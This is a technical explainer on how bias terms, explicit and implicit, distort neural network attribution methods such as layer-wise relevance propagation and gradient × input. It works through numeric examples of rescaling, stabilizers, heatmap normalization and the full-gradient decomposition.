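# Bias terms in neural network attribution: how explanations credit inputs for what a bias produced

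## What an attribution method does and what a bias does

An attribution method explains one output of a neural network by assigning each input a number for its share of that output. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the output is a score for a class such as "cat". The attributions can be drawn over the image as colours to make a heatmap. Most neurons in such a network also add a constant, called a bias, to the input they receive. This sense of "bias" is unrelated to prejudice or to the error of a statistical estimate. A bias belongs to no pixel but contributes to the score, so an explanation based only on pixels must either divide its contribution among the pixels or leave it out. Researchers who design attribution methods disagree about which to do.

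### A neuron and its bias

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x₁, x₂, … by a weight, then adds up the products and the bias:

z = Σ xᵢwᵢ + b

The sum z is the neuron's pre-activation, and each product xᵢwᵢ is the contribution of one input. A nonlinear function then turns z into the neuron's output. Much of the work on attribution assumes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network consists of layers of these neurons, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the inputs change from one image to the next.

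Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and 1, and a bias of −3. At the input (1, 0.5), the contributions are 2 and 0.5, so the pre-activation is −0.5 and the output is 0. If the first input rises to 2, the contributions sum to 4.5, and the pre-activation and output are both 1.5. The bias therefore sets a threshold, because the neuron fires only when the contributions sum to more than 3. The bias also lowers the output once the neuron fires, keeping it always 3 below the sum of the contributions.

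If the bias is +4 instead, the neuron outputs 4 even when every input is zero. At (0.1, 0.2) the inputs contribute 0.2 each and the output is 4.4, ten elevenths of which comes from the bias. People can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about how much of the 4.4 is due to each input.

### Attributions, heatmaps and completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input, each giving what that input adds to the prediction relative to a reference input, such as a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) separates this from the causal question of how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on an input, which most attribution methods do not answer without further assumptions about the data.

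Attribution has no unique solution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknowns as inputs but only one prediction, so infinitely many lists of numbers could serve as the attribution. Designers of methods therefore start from properties they think a good attribution should have. The most important one for biases is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness as a check on a method's accounting, and consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a quantity, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from a person's credit data.

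The two forms of completeness are equivalent when the output at the reference input is zero. They differ for the neuron with a bias of +4, whose output is 4.4 for the given input and 4 for an all-zero input. Attributions of 0.2 and 0.2 are complete relative to the all-zero input because they add up to the difference between these outputs, 0.4, but they fall 4 short of the output itself. Attributions of 2.2 and 2.2 add up to the output but exceed the difference by 4.

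*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) divides every pixel's score by the largest absolute score in the image before colouring the heatmap. The heatmap therefore shows how the pixels compare with one another, but not how much of the output they account for. In the example above, scores of 0.2 and 0.2 would give the same picture as 2.2 and 2.2.

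People use such pictures to make decisions, or propose to. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognize 57 people by the way they walk, using joint angles and the forces between foot and ground. They coloured the curves of each stride by attribution, with black for values near zero, warm colours for measurements that supported the identification, and cold colours for measurements that counted against it. For one subject, the most strongly coloured measurements included ankle extension late in the stance phase, shortly before the foot leaves the ground. They suggest that clinicians could use such a peculiarity as a starting point for therapy, for instance by strengthening the muscles that extend the ankle. If the attribution highlighted the wrong part of the stride, clinicians could end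 up treating muscles unrelated to the peculiarity.

### Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation

The gradient lists the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. For the small neuron above, the gradient is (2, 1) when the neuron fires and (0, 0) when it does not. The gradient measures sensitivity, not each input's share of the output, since an input of zero can have a large derivative.

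Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the idea to linear models, where practitioners routinely debug a prediction by inspecting each coefficient times its feature value. For a single neuron that has fired, gradient × input returns the contributions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, any attribution method meeting three common requirements equals gradient × input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear. The requirements are completeness, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions), and a condition on how attributions reflect changes in an input.

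Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output score as relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) contrasts LRP, which redistributes the prediction, with gradient × input, which sends local sensitivities backwards.

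A network with two pixels, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to follow the procedure:

| | Contribution of pixel 1 | Contribution of pixel 2 | Output | Weight to the score | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Neuron B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The score is 10. The backward pass assigns a relevance of 6 to neuron A and 4 to neuron B. Neuron A's 6 splits three to one, into 4.5 for pixel 1 and 1.5 for pixel 2. Neuron B's 4 splits in the ratio −1 to 3, which sums to 2, so pixel 1 gets −2 and pixel 2 gets 6. Pixel 1 ends with 2.5 and pixel 2 with 7.5, so the total relevance is 10 at every layer. This layer-by-layer completeness is called conservation in the LRP literature.

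Gradient × input also gives 2.5 and 7.5 here, as expected. Sarpong and Commey list its agreement with the basic form of LRP among the known equivalences for ReLU networks without biases. When neurons have biases, whether the two methods agree depends on the total by which LRP divides. The rule that Bach and colleagues give for networks in general divides by the pre-activation z, which includes the bias. Each input then receives the fraction xᵢwᵢ/z of the neuron's relevance, the fraction b/z reaches no input, and the two methods still agree. The neuron with a bias of +4 passes back 0.2 to each of its two inputs out of a total of 4.4, and the remaining 4 stays with the bias.

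Relevance that stays behind like this is absorbed relevance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as conserving relevance except for the share absorbed by biases and stabilizers, which are small numbers that keep the division from producing huge values when the total is close to zero. Bach and colleagues also illustrate their rule on a small network without biases, where the total is the sum of the contributions. For the neuron with a bias of +4, dividing by that sum would send all 4.4 back to the inputs and multiply each contribution by eleven.

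### What a whole network adds: the local intercept

A single neuron has one bias, whose effect is easy to see. A network may have thousands of biases, in layers with ReLUs in between, but their joint effect on any given output can still be seen simply, because each ReLU either passes its pre-activation on unchanged or outputs zero. For a given input, some neurons fire and the others do not, and small enough changes to the input leave that pattern the same unless some pre-activation is exactly zero. As long as the pattern holds, the network only multiplies and adds.

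Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(3x − 6). The output is the first neuron plus twice the second, plus a bias of 1. At x = 1 only the first neuron fires, and around that point the output equals x + 3. At x = 3 both fire, and the output equals (x + 2) + 2(3x − 6) + 1 = 7x − 9.

The general case works the same way. For a network with one hidden layer, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden neuron that fires at x and a 0 for every other. Then

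f(x) = w₂ᵀD(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (w₂ᵀDW₁)x + (w₂ᵀDb₁ + b₂)

where W₁ and b₁ hold the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and w₂ and b₂ those of the output. The first bracket is the gradient. The second is a constant, as long as D does not change. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) carries the same working through three hidden layers: every layer with biases adds one more constant term, multiplied by the weights of all the layers after it, with the silent neurons struck out.

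So near any given input a ReLU network equals a linear function w·x + b. The constant b is the local intercept. It equals the output minus the sum of gradient × input, so one can compute it without looking inside the network. In the example, at x = 1 the output is 4 and gradient × input is 1, so the intercept is 3. At x = 3 the output is 12 and gradient × input is 21, so the intercept is −9. The biases are the same at both points, but different neurons fire, which changes which biases reach the output and what they are multiplied by.

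The local intercept can even account for the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to argue against gradients as an attribution method. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive, so the derivative is 0 and gradient × input assigns nothing to x, although the output is 1. The local linear function there has w = 0 and an intercept of 1.

In a ReLU network with no biases, gradient × input is complete and the local intercept is zero everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) give a short proof in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number k multiplies the output by k. If k is 1 + ε, for a small positive ε, the output grows by εf(x). By the definition of the gradient, it also grows by ε times the sum of gradient × input, so that sum equals f(x). *Measuring and improving the quality of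 visual explanations* (2020) concludes that input attributions alone can decompose the class score of a zero-bias network, but that a complete decomposition generally has to take the biases into account.

Srinivas and Fleuret also observe that a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, the D weights and the constant, while a heatmap has only D numbers. Leaving out the constant seems harmless in a linear model, where it is the same for every input, but in a deep network it varies with the input, as the example with −9 and 3 shows.

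### Constants that nobody stored as biases

Counting the bias parameters of a network does not find every constant in it. Many image networks use batch normalization, a step that keeps the values inside the network in a steady range during training. For each neuron it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. In the trained network μ and σ are fixed running averages from training, so the step amounts to

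γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)z + (β − γμ/σ)

and the last bracket acts exactly like a bias. With a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the step halves the pre-activation and subtracts 2.5. Srinivas and Fleuret call such constants implicit biases, and they observed that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters.

They extend the term to nonlinearities other than ReLU. Near a given pre-activation, one can approximate a smooth curve by its tangent, which generally has a nonzero intercept. For example, the sigmoid function equals 0.5 at z = 0, where slope times pre-activation is 0, so the whole 0.5 is an implicit bias. A ReLU has no implicit bias because both of its straight pieces pass through the origin.

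Layer normalization, which is standard in transformers, is a less clear case. It computes the mean and variance separately for each input, so the amount it subtracts is not constant. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that this dependence breaks conservation in LRP, and that some transformer-specific rules therefore hold the mean and variance fixed at their values for the given input. Such a rule treats the subtracted mean as another constant. Whether layer normalization has an implicit bias therefore depends partly on the attribution method, which suggests that a bias's share may not be as well defined as the bias itself.

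### The question

When a neuron's output is large because of a constant, it is unclear what an explanation in terms of inputs should say. The neuron with the output of 4.4 is the simplest case, and the same problem arises in a deep network at every neuron with a bias, explicit or implicit. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) identifies the handling of the bias as one of the things that distinguish the variants of LRP, and methods outside LRP also differ on it. There are four main approaches. An explanation can give the bias its own share, next to the shares of the inputs. It can divide the bias's share among the inputs, so that their attributions add up to the whole output. It can explain only the difference between the output and the output at a reference input. Or one can build the network without biases, so that there is no constant to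 assign.

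## How small inputs get credit for a large bias

Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of 9.9 and two inputs that contribute 0.06 and 0.04. Its pre-activation and output are both 10. If this output is also the network's score, LRP starts with a relevance of 10 at the neuron and has to pass it back to the inputs.

Suppose two inputs add 0.06 and 0.04 to a pre-activation, the bias adds 9.9, and the total of 10 is the score. If LRP divides each input's contribution by the pre-activation, the inputs receive relevance of 0.06 and 0.04, and the other 9.9 stays with the bias. If LRP divides by the sum of the inputs' contributions, 0.1, the inputs receive 6 and 4. These attributions add up to the score, as completeness requires, but each is 100 times what the input added to the pre-activation.

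The multiplier of 100 is the neuron's rescaling factor. The inputs' contributions to a neuron with pre-activation z and bias b sum to z − b, so attributing all of z to the inputs multiplies each contribution by z/(z − b). This factor is close to 1 when the bias is small compared with the sum of the contributions, and it grows without limit as that sum approaches zero.

Large contributions can also sum to nearly zero if they cancel. When small contributions cancel, the magnification gets worse. With contributions of 0.06 and −0.05 and a bias of 9.99, the output is again 10, but the factor is now 1,000 and the inputs receive 60 and −50. A heatmap of these numbers shows strong evidence for the class next to strong evidence against it, although the two inputs together moved the score by 0.01.

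| Contributions | Bias | Pre-activation | Attributions, dividing by the pre-activation | Attributions, dividing by the sum of contributions | Rescaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.04 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 6 and 4 | 100 |
| 0.06 and −0.05 | 9.99 | 10 | 0.06 and −0.05 | 60 and −50 | 1,000 |
| −2 and −3 | 15 | 10 | −2 and −3 | 4 and 6 | −2 |
| 6 and 4 | −9.9 | 0.1 | 6 and 4 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.01 |

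In the row with contributions of −2 and −3, both inputs lower the neuron's value, and it fires only because of its bias. Dividing by the sum of the contributions reverses their signs, so the heatmap would show both inputs as supporting the score. This cannot happen in a ReLU network without biases, because a neuron there fires only if its contributions sum to a positive number.

A negative bias has the opposite effect to a positive one and reduces the credit the inputs get. In the last row, the inputs contribute 10 and the bias is −9.9, so the output is 0.1. When the total excludes the bias, the inputs share only 0.1 of credit.

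Setting the first input to zero for the neuron in the first row lowers the output by 0.06, which is the attribution that LRP gives when it divides by the pre-activation. For the neuron in the last row, setting either input to zero lowers the output from 0.1 to 0, a change that matches neither the attribution of 6 nor that of 0.06. Including the bias in the total prevents the magnification, but it does not make every attribution equal to the effect of removing the input.

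### Different factors in one network

If every neuron had the same rescaling factor, the heatmap would hardly change, because the usual colouring shows only the ratios between attributions, and 6 and 4 have the same ratio as 0.06 and 0.04. When the factors differ between neurons, the ranking of the pixels can change.

Suppose neuron A receives a contribution of 0.1 from pixel 1 and has a bias of 9.9, while neuron B receives 5 from pixel 2 and has no bias. The score is the sum of their outputs, 10 + 5 = 15. If the totals used to divide each neuron's output include the bias, 0.1 is assigned to pixel 1, 5 to pixel 2 and 9.9 to the bias. If the totals leave out the bias, all 10 of neuron A's output is assigned to pixel 1, and pixel 2 still gets 5. Pixel 1 is then the most prominent point of the heatmap, although setting it to zero would lower the score by only 0.1, compared with 5 for pixel 2.

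The factors also multiply from layer to layer. Suppose the neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 feeds its output of 10 to a second neuron through a weight of 0.01. It contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and if the second neuron has a bias of 0.9, the score is 1. The second neuron's rescaling factor is then 1/0.1 = 10. If the totals leave out the biases, the first neuron receives the whole relevance of 1 and passes 0.6 and 0.4 to the inputs. If the totals include them, it receives 0.1 and passes on 0.0006 and 0.0004. These results differ by a factor of 1,000, the product of the two neurons' rescaling factors, 100 and 10.

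Even modest biases can have a large combined effect, because their factors multiply across layers. A factor of 2 at each of ten layers multiplies a contribution by 1,024. In a real network, a pixel reaches the score along many paths, each with its own product of factors, some possibly negative, so dividing the finished heatmap by a constant cannot undo the effect.

### The basic rule and the stabilizer

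In symbols, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i to neuron j and Rⱼ for the relevance of neuron j, the general rule of Bach and colleagues passes to input i the relevance

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Later papers call this basic rule LRP-0 or the z-rule. Adding up what all the inputs receive gives

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

so the bias absorbs the share bⱼ/zⱼ, which is 99% for the neuron with a bias of 9.9. Bach and colleagues write that the bias absorbs relevance or injects it, and both verbs are needed, since this "share" can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. In the last row of the table it is −99: the neuron has a relevance of 0.1, and its inputs receive 10 between them. In the row with contributions of −2 and −3 it is 1.5, so the bias absorbs 15 out of a relevance of 10 and the inputs are left with −5.

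In the original paper, Bach and colleagues require that the relevances a neuron passes to its inputs add up to its own relevance. Just after giving the rule, however, they describe it as approximating this, and the approximation is poor for a neuron that passes on 1% of its relevance. Later work on LRP is more explicit about the exception. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares conservation to Kirchhoff's first law, that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out, and notes the exception in a footnote. According to *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), exact conservation requires a rule that loses no relevance and biases that contribute nothing, and training the network with its biases set to zero meets the second condition.

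The stabilizer guards against a different problem, a zⱼ close to zero. Bach and colleagues add a small number ε to the denominator if zⱼ is positive or zero and subtract it if zⱼ is negative. For a positive zⱼ the inputs then receive

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε))

The stabilizer, like the bias, absorbs relevance, and Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε absorbs all of it. For a layer without biases, *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives the lost share as ε/(|z| + ε), where z is the total. Half of the relevance is lost when |z| equals ε, and very little when |z| is much larger.

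It is tempting to think of the stabilizer as a remedy for large biases as well. Take the first neuron again, without the bias in the total, and set ε to 0.1. The denominator rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the inputs receive 3 and 2, and the other half of the relevance vanishes. The magnification falls from 100 to 50. But the 5 that vanishes has nothing to do with the bias's 9.9, as one can see by varying ε:

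| ε | Inputs receive, without the bias in the total | Relevance lost | Inputs receive, with the bias in the total | Relevance kept by bias and stabilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 4 | 0 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.45 and 3.64 | 0.91 | 0.0599 and 0.0400 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 0.0594 and 0.0396 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.0060 and 0.0040 | 9.99 | 0.0055 and 0.0036 | 9.99 |

All three nonzero values of ε come from published experiments. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compares LRP heatmaps made with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1 at every layer and describes it as relatively large. If the total leaves out the bias, the credit given to the two inputs ranges from 10 down to 0.01 depending on ε, which the analyst picks for numerical reasons. Choosing between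 0, 0.01 and 0.1 makes almost no difference for this neuron when the total includes the bias.

### Does LRP really magnify tiny inputs?

In the blog post *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, Hobson (2022) argues that a number inside a network is sometimes large almost entirely because of a bias, and that the method of Bach and colleagues then scales up tiny inputs or tiny weights to account for that number. On this view, the scaling also causes the numerical instability that the stabilizer is meant to contain.

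The arithmetic is right for a rule that divides by the sum of the inputs' contributions, as in the neuron with attributions of 6 and 4. It is wrong for the basic rule that Bach and colleagues published, because their zⱼ includes the bias, so the inputs receive 0.06 and 0.04. The complaint does apply to redistributing the bias's relevance among the inputs afterwards, an option they mention in a single sentence.

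Hobson did not work from the original paper, though, but from the restatement by Samek and colleagues, all five of whom had also been authors of the original. They write the neuron's output with a bias, as σ(Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ), where σ is the nonlinearity. Their propagation rule, however, is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ + ε · sign(Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ)) · Rⱼ

and the denominator has no bias in it. They also claim that the rule satisfies conservation, with a caveat only for the stabilizer. As written it does, precisely because no share goes to a bias. So Hobson read the formula correctly, and the complaint holds for LRP in that form. Whether Samek and colleagues left the bias out of their computations too, or only out of the formula, is a separate matter that the formula cannot settle.

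Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) start from the same formula in *Not Just A Black Box* but assume that the denominator includes the bias, on the grounds that conservation would otherwise fail. That reason is questionable. If only the inputs receive credit, including the bias breaks conservation, as the factor 1 − b/z shows. With the bias included, conservation holds only if the bias receives credit too.

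Both forms are still in use. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, includes the bias in the sum over lower-layer neurons, treating it as the weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. Sarpong and Commey give the total as the sum of the contributions alone and describe LRP as conserving relevance by construction. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) says the stabilizer guards against a sum of input contributions close to zero, whereas *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says it guards against a pre-activation close to zero. These conditions are different, since the neuron with a bias of 9.9 has a large pre-activation but a very small sum of contributions.

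Software packages can differ in the same way. Koenen (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, compared two LRP packages on a network with a single input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, whose output is 0.75. Using a variant of LRP that handles positive and negative contributions separately, innsight gave the input a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate gave it 1. Koenen thinks innvestigate probably counts the negative bias among the positive terms. The basic rule also gives 0.75 if the total leaves out the bias and 1 if the total includes it. Readers therefore cannot tell from a description such as "we used LRP" whether a heatmap contains rescaled contributions.

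### Why the divisions cancel in ReLU networks

When the total includes the bias, LRP's divisions turn out to be unnecessary in a ReLU network. Shrikumar and colleagues show this by following the relevance through two layers. Let k be the output neuron, j a neuron in the layer before it and i an input. LRP starts with Rₖ = xₖ, the output itself. The first backward step gives

Rⱼ = (xⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · xₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ

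because a ReLU that fires outputs its own pre-activation, so xₖ = zₖ. The next step gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · xⱼwⱼₖ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼwⱼₖ

where the last sum runs over the neurons that fire. Each of them has xⱼ = zⱼ, and the two cancel. A silent neuron has an output of 0, so it receives no relevance and passes none on. What remains in the last sum is the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ, and Rᵢ is gradient × input. Further layers repeat the same step.

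The equivalence still holds with max pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest of several values, because both methods send everything back to that value. If the network ends in a sigmoid or a similar function, Shrikumar and colleagues start from the value before that function is applied. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proves the same equivalence with the biases treated as input neurons, and concludes that LRP then gives a valid decomposition of the function the network computes for a given data point. It adds that this decomposition assumes data without structured noise or distracting patterns.

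The derivation also shows how leaving out the bias distorts the attributions. Each zⱼ in a denominator becomes zⱼ − bⱼ, while the xⱼ in the numerator still equals zⱼ. The two no longer cancel, so every firing neuron on a path contributes a factor of zⱼ/(zⱼ − bⱼ). LRP without the bias in its totals is therefore gradient × input with each path's contribution multiplied by the factors along that path.

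Omitting the bias from the denominator also causes numerical instability in ReLU networks. When the bias is included, a ReLU neuron with a pre-activation close to zero has an output close to zero, so its relevance is also small and the quotient of the two remains finite. Shrikumar and colleagues note that LRP approaches gradient × input as ε goes to zero, and that computing gradient × input directly avoids the instability. If the denominator omits the bias, a neuron can have an output of 10 and a denominator of 0.001, which makes the quotient very large. Hobson is therefore right to connect the instability with the magnification of small inputs in ReLU networks, but both come from the missing bias.

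Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the argument to any nonlinearity f. They prove that LRP with a negligible stabilizer is the input times a modified gradient, in which f(z)/z replaces the derivative f′(z) at every neuron. (Their general formula puts the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input if taken literally, but they count it only once in the proof.) For a firing ReLU, both expressions are 1. For tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z, which never becomes large.

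The sigmoid is different because it outputs 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01 its output is about 0.5025, so f(z)/z is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues observed that LRP's attributions for networks with such functions are concentrated on a few features. To test this, they removed random sets of features from an input and correlated the change in the output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. They used 100 random sets of each size and averaged the results over 1,000 samples. On networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, LRP matched gradient × input when the nonlinearities were ReLUs, but failed when they were sigmoids or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that does not pass through the origin. They speculate that the large values of f(z)/z cause the failure.

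This failure is another case of the bias problem. The sigmoid's output of 0.5 at zero acts as an implicit bias, and the LRP denominator omits it even when it includes the stored bias. At a pre-activation of z = 0.01, slope times pre-activation accounts for 0.0025 of the output, but LRP attributes the whole 0.5025 to the inputs, a rescaling factor of about 201. Including the bias parameters prevents magnified input attributions in a ReLU network, but not in a network with other constants.

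### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) propose removing the division and keeping the rest of the backward pass. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, they blame small denominators for the poor heatmaps they got from the basic rule, which they define without a bias in the total. They trained a network of three fully connected layers on MNIST digits placed on uneven grey backgrounds. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels the basic rule ranked highest were not convincingly related to the digit. The results for VGG16, a larger image network, also disappointed them.

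Their rule multiplies each contribution by the relevance of the neuron it goes into and divides by the number of that neuron's inputs, which is never small enough to cause trouble:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (1/Mⱼ) · xᵢwᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

For the neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 and a relevance of 10, this gives 0.3 and 0.2. Nyiri and Gibaru point out that a neuron also causes no difficulty when its contributions cancel exactly and it fires because of its bias. In residual networks, where a shortcut carries values past some of the layers, they do have to divide by sums of attributions to put the two branches on the same scale.

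In exchange, they give up exact conservation and require the attributions to add up to the score only after multiplication by a common factor. This is a weak requirement, because any list of numbers with a nonzero sum meets it. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, with a score of 10, their rule gives 35 and 45, while LRP and gradient × input give 2.5 and 7.5. Pixel 1's share of the total rises from 25% to 44%, even though this network has no biases.

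This happens because Rⱼ already contains the output of neuron j. The credit a pixel receives along a path is therefore its contribution multiplied by the outputs of all the neurons on that path, and those outputs include the neurons' biases. In the network with neurons A and B above, pixel 1 contributes 0.1 and pixel 2 contributes 5. Relative LRP gives pixel 1 one twenty-fifth of the credit pixel 2 gets, although its contribution is only one-fiftieth as large. The basic rule without biases is far less accurate, giving pixel 1 twice as much credit as pixel 2. But if neuron A's bias rises from 9.9 to 999.9, its output rises from 10 to 1,000, and Relative LRP gives pixel 1 four times as much credit as pixel 2, even though neither pixel's contribution has changed. Relative LRP solves the problem of small denominators, but inputs can still get credit for a bias.

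Relative LRP is also close to the stabilized rule, although it has no adjustable settings. When ε is much larger than every total zⱼ, dividing by zⱼ + ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε, so the stabilized rule becomes xᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ/ε. In a fully connected ReLU network with the biases included in the totals, this gives the same heatmap as Relative LRP, apart from a constant factor.

Nyiri and Gibaru test their rule, Relative LRP, by keeping only an image's highest-ranked pixels, blackening the rest, and checking whether the network still classifies the image correctly. On the modified digits, all the methods they compare soon exceed 95% accuracy as they keep more pixels. When they rank pixels by the absolute value of Relative LRP's attributions, keeping the top 5% gives more than 98% accuracy in every digit class. But the LRP formulas they give for comparison all omit the bias, so the experiment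 does not show whether restoring it to the denominator would have worked equally well.

### The second rescaling, in the colours

A heatmap can make even correct attributions misleading. When the total includes the bias, the first neuron's inputs receive 0.06 and 0.04, together 1% of the score. The usual scaling divides each attribution by the largest, which turns these values into 1 and 0.67, the same result as for 6 and 4. The first pixel then gets the strongest colour and looks decisive, while the heatmap leaves out the 99% that belongs to the bias. Unlike the rescaling inside LRP, this division never changes which pixel is brightest.

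Bach and colleagues discuss the effect without referring to biases, in an older kind of classifier that scores an image by counting local features. They write that dividing by the largest value in each image assumes the image contains at least one of the classes. If it does, the normalization can bring out weak evidence, which they found useful for detecting a class. But a few features that would otherwise look like noise can dominate the heatmap when the image contains none of the classes. Their remedy is global normalization, which divides by the largest value across a set of images and so preserves differences in magnitude between them. They consider it more suitable for showing how the classifier decides.

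Global normalization also helps with biases, as long as the images differ in how much of the score comes from the inputs. If two images each score 10, the first might have pixel attributions of 0.06 and 0.04 and the second 6 and 3. Normalizing each image separately gives both a pixel at full strength. Dividing both by the common maximum of 6 reduces the first image's attributions to 0.01 and 0.007, so its pixels nearly disappear, which fairly reflects their part in the score. But if biases supply most of the score for every image in the set, the common maximum is tiny too, and all the heatmaps have bright pixels again.

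Dividing an image's attributions by its score gives values that do not depend on the other images. The first image's attributions become 0.006 and 0.004, the fractions of the score that its pixels supply. This works less well when the score is close to zero or when the biases lower it. In the one-input network of the previous section, gradient × input was 21 at x = 3 and the output was 12, so the single input would get 175% of the score. The local intercept accounts for the other −75%, and a reader can make sense of the 175% only if the explanation also reports the −75%.

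## Giving the bias its own share

A courier charges 5 for every delivery plus 2 per kilometre, so a delivery of 3 kilometres costs 11, of which 6 is for the distance and 5 is the basic charge. A linear model f(x) = Σ xᵢwᵢ + b can be split the same way, with xᵢwᵢ credited to input i and b to the bias. If the delivery is 100 metres away, the bill is 5.2 and the distance accounts for 0.2 of it. Attributing the whole 5.2 to the distance would imply a rate of 52 per kilometre, 26 times the real one.

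The usual test for crediting an input also applies to the bias. Setting input i to zero lowers the output of a linear model by xᵢwᵢ, and setting the bias to zero lowers it by b. If the first drop is a good reason to credit the input with xᵢwᵢ, the second is an equally good reason to credit the bias with b. Srinivas and Fleuret extend this accounting to deep networks, where a bias may pass through several layers of ReLUs before reaching the output.

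### Turning biases into inputs

A bias of b adds b to a neuron's pre-activation, and so does an input of 1 with a weight of b. Replacing the bias with an extra input that always equals 1 and has a weight of b therefore leaves the neuron's output unchanged.

A whole network can be treated this way by adding one such input for each of its F biases, which increases the number of inputs from D to D + F. If a bias belongs to a later layer, the earlier layers can pass its 1 forward unchanged using weights of 1, because ReLU(1) = 1. The 1 is then multiplied by the weight b only at the neuron that used to have the bias. The enlarged network has no biases, and it gives the same output as the original for every image as long as the extra inputs stay at 1.

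LRP becomes simpler in the enlarged network. The two versions of its rule differ in whether the total includes the bias, but they become the same when the contributions sum to the pre-activation, as they do here. In the neuron with a bias of 9.9, for example, the extra input receives the 9.9 that the bias would have absorbed, so no relevance is lost and no contribution is magnified. If a separate number for each bias isn't needed, a single constant input of 1 can feed all the neurons, and its relevance is the sum of all the bias shares.

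*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* used the idea in 2016, before Srinivas and Fleuret built their method on it. A conference reviewer of their paper pointed this out and said the novelty was in their treatment of implicit biases.

### The full-gradient decomposition

For a ReLU network, the construction leads to the formula

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient × input. The second multiplies each bias by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. Srinivas and Fleuret call these products bias-gradients. They call the input gradients and bias-gradients together full-gradients.

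The proof uses the scaling property of networks without biases: multiplying all the inputs by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, so gradient × input adds up to the output. Write g(x, u) for the enlarged network, where u holds the F extra inputs. Since it has no biases,

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ · ∂g/∂uⱼ = g(x, u)

When every uⱼ is 1, g(x, u) is f(x), and the first sum is gradient × input for the original network. The second sum is then the sum of the derivatives ∂g/∂uⱼ. Since uⱼ enters the network only in the product uⱼbⱼ, a small change in uⱼ has bⱼ times the effect of an equal change in bⱼ. So ∂g/∂uⱼ = bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ, which completes the proof.

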